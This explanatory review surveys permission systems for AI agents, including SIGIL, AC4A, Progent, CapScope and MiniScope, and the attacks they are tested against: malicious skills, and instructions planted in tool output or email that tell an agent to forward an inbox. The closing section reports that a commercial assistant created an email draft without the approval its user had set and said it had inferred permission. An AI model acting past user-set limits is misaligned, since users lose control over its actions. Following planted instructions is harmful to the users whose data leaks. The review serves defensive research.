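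Under this rule, the receipts skill needs a new approval to search for receipts, even though that is its main job. If the user also loads a spelling skill that declares no tools, the intersection is empty and every tool needs approval. Users who load more varied skills will get more approval prompts. Shen, Feng and colleagues measured how many attacks the rule stopped, but not how many prompts it added or how many legitimate tasks it interrupted.

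The researchers report that the rule mitigated 90.2% of attacks in a test with 33 malicious skills that relied on interactions between skills. That isn't a whole number of attacks, and they mention only one miss, so the figure may be an average over several runs. The missed attack stayed within the permissions that the skills shared. They also say the test doesn't show that the rule protects against skills that influence each other through shared text, outputs or file formats. In the example above, the backup skill could still write false figures into a spreadsheet that the receipts skill later reads.

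The loader passes these limits to the model along with the skills' instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues found in *FORTIS* that a model can read a limit and still exceed it, so enforcing these limits would also require software that checks each call. Shen, Feng and colleagues describe SIGIL as a complement to such software.

The registry's other weak point is the audit. In a test on 1,079 skills, a vote among six automated methods was right 97.6% of the time and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the harmless skills. But each method's vote counted equally, unlike in the proposed committee, and the researchers had also used scanners to help choose and label the test skills.

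### Translating the user's own words

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets the user write the limit instead of relying on the skill's author. It divides an application's data into a hierarchy, such as years, months and days in a calendar. A permission combines a part of that hierarchy with an action, such as reading or creating. For example, the user might type "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule". A language model turns this into permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(July)`, and the user can check and edit that permission before it takes effect.

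Checking the formal version matters because small differences in it can have large effects. In AC4A's notation, a question mark stands for every possible value. If the user left out the year, a model might produce `Year(?)::Month(July)`, which covers every July in the calendar. A user who didn't know the notation could easily miss this. AC4A can also translate permissions back into ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but can again obscure details.

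When the agent calls a tool, the application works out which permissions that call requires. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted. If anything remains, it blocks the call and shows the user what is missing. The system prompt can tell the agent to respond in one of four ways:

| Mode | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission |
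| Skip | The agent suggests another approach or asks how to proceed |
| Infer | A model drafts the missing permission, and the user decides whether to grant it |
| YOLO | A model drafts the permission and grants it automatically |

Sharma and Grossman describe the last mode as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

A demonstration of AC4A used a task involving Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user granted permission to read the calendar for June 2026, AC4A blocked an attempt to read July and another to add an event on 29 June. It later blocked the agent from booking a particular flight until the user allowed that booking, and also blocked access to the credit card. When the agent worked through a web browser, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes.

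These demonstrations show that the checks work in the chosen cases. Sharma and Grossman didn't measure how often the model translated sentences correctly, so we don't know how often a user would have to correct its translation. They also didn't measure how many attacks the system stopped or how many tasks it prevented.

AC4A also relies on the application to describe each call correctly. If a calendar application reports that a call reads only January when it reads through mid-February, AC4A will allow access to data the user never approved. On web pages, an element that nobody has mapped to a permission stays visible. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's most significant practical limitation, since a website update can make them wrong.

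AC4A's permission format can't directly express some reasonable limits, such as allowing only purchases under $200. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent with permission to change one event on a given day could later use it to delete another. Sharma and Grossman leave open how to decide what the right permissions are.

### Deriving rules from the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to derive rules from the user's task, so the user doesn't have to write permissions. The rules limit which tools can be called and with what arguments. If the user asks for a summary to be sent to Alice on Slack, a rule can allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that doesn't match one.

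The agent often lacks information it needs at the start. In the paper's example, the user asks it to carry out the instructions in an email, so it has to read the email before it can choose its tools. A model then proposes new rules, and Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to check whether they would allow any additional tool calls. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. If another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, the model might propose a rule that allows forwarding, but the rule can't take effect without approval.

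Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the information that tools return. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

Those results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the generated rules rather than a person's decisions. Refusing all expansions blocked slightly more attacks in AgentDojo, and having a person review the initial rules and every expansion reduced successful attacks to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, which might help people pay attention to them. The experiment shows what careful review can achieve, but it didn't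 test how carefully ordinary users would review.

The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The model had to rely on the developer's wording to decide which tools the task needed, so a misleading description could influence the rules. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, using their own knowledge of which tools to trust, no attacks succeeded.

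*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts the scope a task needs before the agent sees any project contents or tool output, which an attacker could have written. The predicted scope limits the whole task, including any work the agent passes to other agents. Predicting early protects the prediction from planted text, but the prediction has to cover needs that the agent will discover only later.

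Surapani and colleagues point out that dividing a natural-language task into parts, each with its own permissions, can be ambiguous even without an attacker, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. They recommend measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. By that standard, the evidence for most of these systems is incomplete.

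MiniScope tries to find the smallest set of account permissions that a task requires. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it determines which OAuth scopes include others and then assigns penalties to choose among the remaining options, but doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. There may not be. For example, the receipts plugin might work with either permission to read the whole mailbox or permission to read and delete messages in the "Receipts" folder, and neither permission includes the other. Choosing the "least" one means deciding whether lost receipts or a stranger reading private mail would harm the user more.

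*Incomparable Minima* notes that ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose unnecessarily powerful tools, excluded scenarios where the difference in power was ambiguous. The benchmark's scores therefore provide little evidence of how agents handle choices like the one above.

### What enforcement can guarantee

Enforcement can keep an agent's actions within the permissions somebody granted, but it can't establish that those permissions match what the task needs, which is what an auditor most wants to know. The table covers these two issues separately and assumes that each system's software works as intended.

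| System | What enforcement can guarantee | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | A call that maps to an undeclared capability doesn't run | Whether the declared capabilities are justified, and whether the small agent has read a script correctly |
| SIGIL | The loaded files match the approved ones | Whether the auditors should have approved them |
| AC4A | A call runs only if the user's grants cover what the application reports that it needs | Whether the grants reflect the user's wishes, and whether the application's report is right |
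| Progent | The set of allowed calls doesn't grow without approval | Whether the initial rules and later approvals were right |

A check can work perfectly and still allow a forbidden action if the record it relies on is false. *Janus* (2026) presents a system that writes a signed record before an agent acts and uses only that record to decide whether to allow the action. The researchers tested it with an agent that handled loan requests and had a lending limit. To test the check alone, they replaced the agent's judgement with a program that approved everything. In one version of this test, the system refused all 20 loans recorded as over the limit but paid four others that exceeded it, because the record understated the amount requested. In another version, it refused all 21 and paid three for the same reason. The signatures could not reveal these errors because they could show only that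 nobody had altered the record after it was signed.

Describing each action correctly may also not be enough. A permitted message to a permitted recipient can still carry data the user wanted to withhold, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

### Comparing ways to involve the user

Someone still has to decide what the agent may do, and sometimes only the user has the necessary information. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give the example of an email asking for details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and an agent often can't tell. (Their system is unrelated to the one that handled loans, despite having the same name.)

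Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. The users' answers could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the burden of deciding. But no design worked best in every situation, and the results depended partly on whether the simulation accounted for users getting tired of prompts.

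One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that, in these simulations, a rule that suited one case might not suit a later one. For example, if the user allows one receipt to go to the accountant, a model might conclude that the accountant can have all receipts, including those from the pharmacy. Tests with simulated users can find such problems with little effort, but they can't show whether real people would notice the broader rule or find the decisions easier.

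### What current designs and products offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 designs that let individual users set limits on agents. They included eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source system without a paper, all from 2024 to 2026. For each design, they examined how users state their limits, how the system turns those statements into rules and how it enforces them. They identified three common aims:

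| Aim | Designs that pursue it |
|---|---|
| Little effort for users, such as letting them write ordinary sentences or predicting what they want | 12 |
| Formally defined rules | 11 |
| Predictable enforcement, where software without AI applies the rules or the user decides directly | 12 |

They conclude that none of the 21 designs fully achieves all three. AC4A and a system called PRUDENTIA come closest. AC4A accepts ordinary sentences, but its description of data types is not a complete formal system, and it relies on functions from applications that might themselves use AI. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and predictable enforcement but requires the user to answer too many questions.

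The conclusion depends on how strictly the categories are applied. Michael and Roesner list one design, FORGE, under all three aims and don't explain why it falls short. Progent also seems close, because a model can write its rules from the user's task, but they don't count it among the low-effort designs. It would be safer to conclude that combining all three aims is rare, though they think it is technically achievable.

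They also found gaps that would matter to an auditor. None of the designs includes a proof that its enforcement software works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those, including MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions. Six designs don't specify what kind of attacker or failure they are meant to protect against, which makes it hard to judge whether their tests were adequate.

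In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex. They could observe the settings and the agents' actions but couldn't inspect the companies' internal software, and the products may have changed since.

Most of these agents relied on frequent approval prompts. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked users to approve every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode instead controlled a remote browser that users could not set permissions for, and it could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

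Codex had a clearly labelled option, off by default, to let a model review actions. Once a user switched it on, it applied to every tool in the session. In Claude Cowork, the researchers could not withdraw an agent's access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. In the browser's technical log, the request carried the label `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry supports the researchers' conclusion that a model sometimes decided whether approval was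 needed. Creating a draft is less serious than sending it, but a user could prevent unapproved drafts only by blocking the tool.
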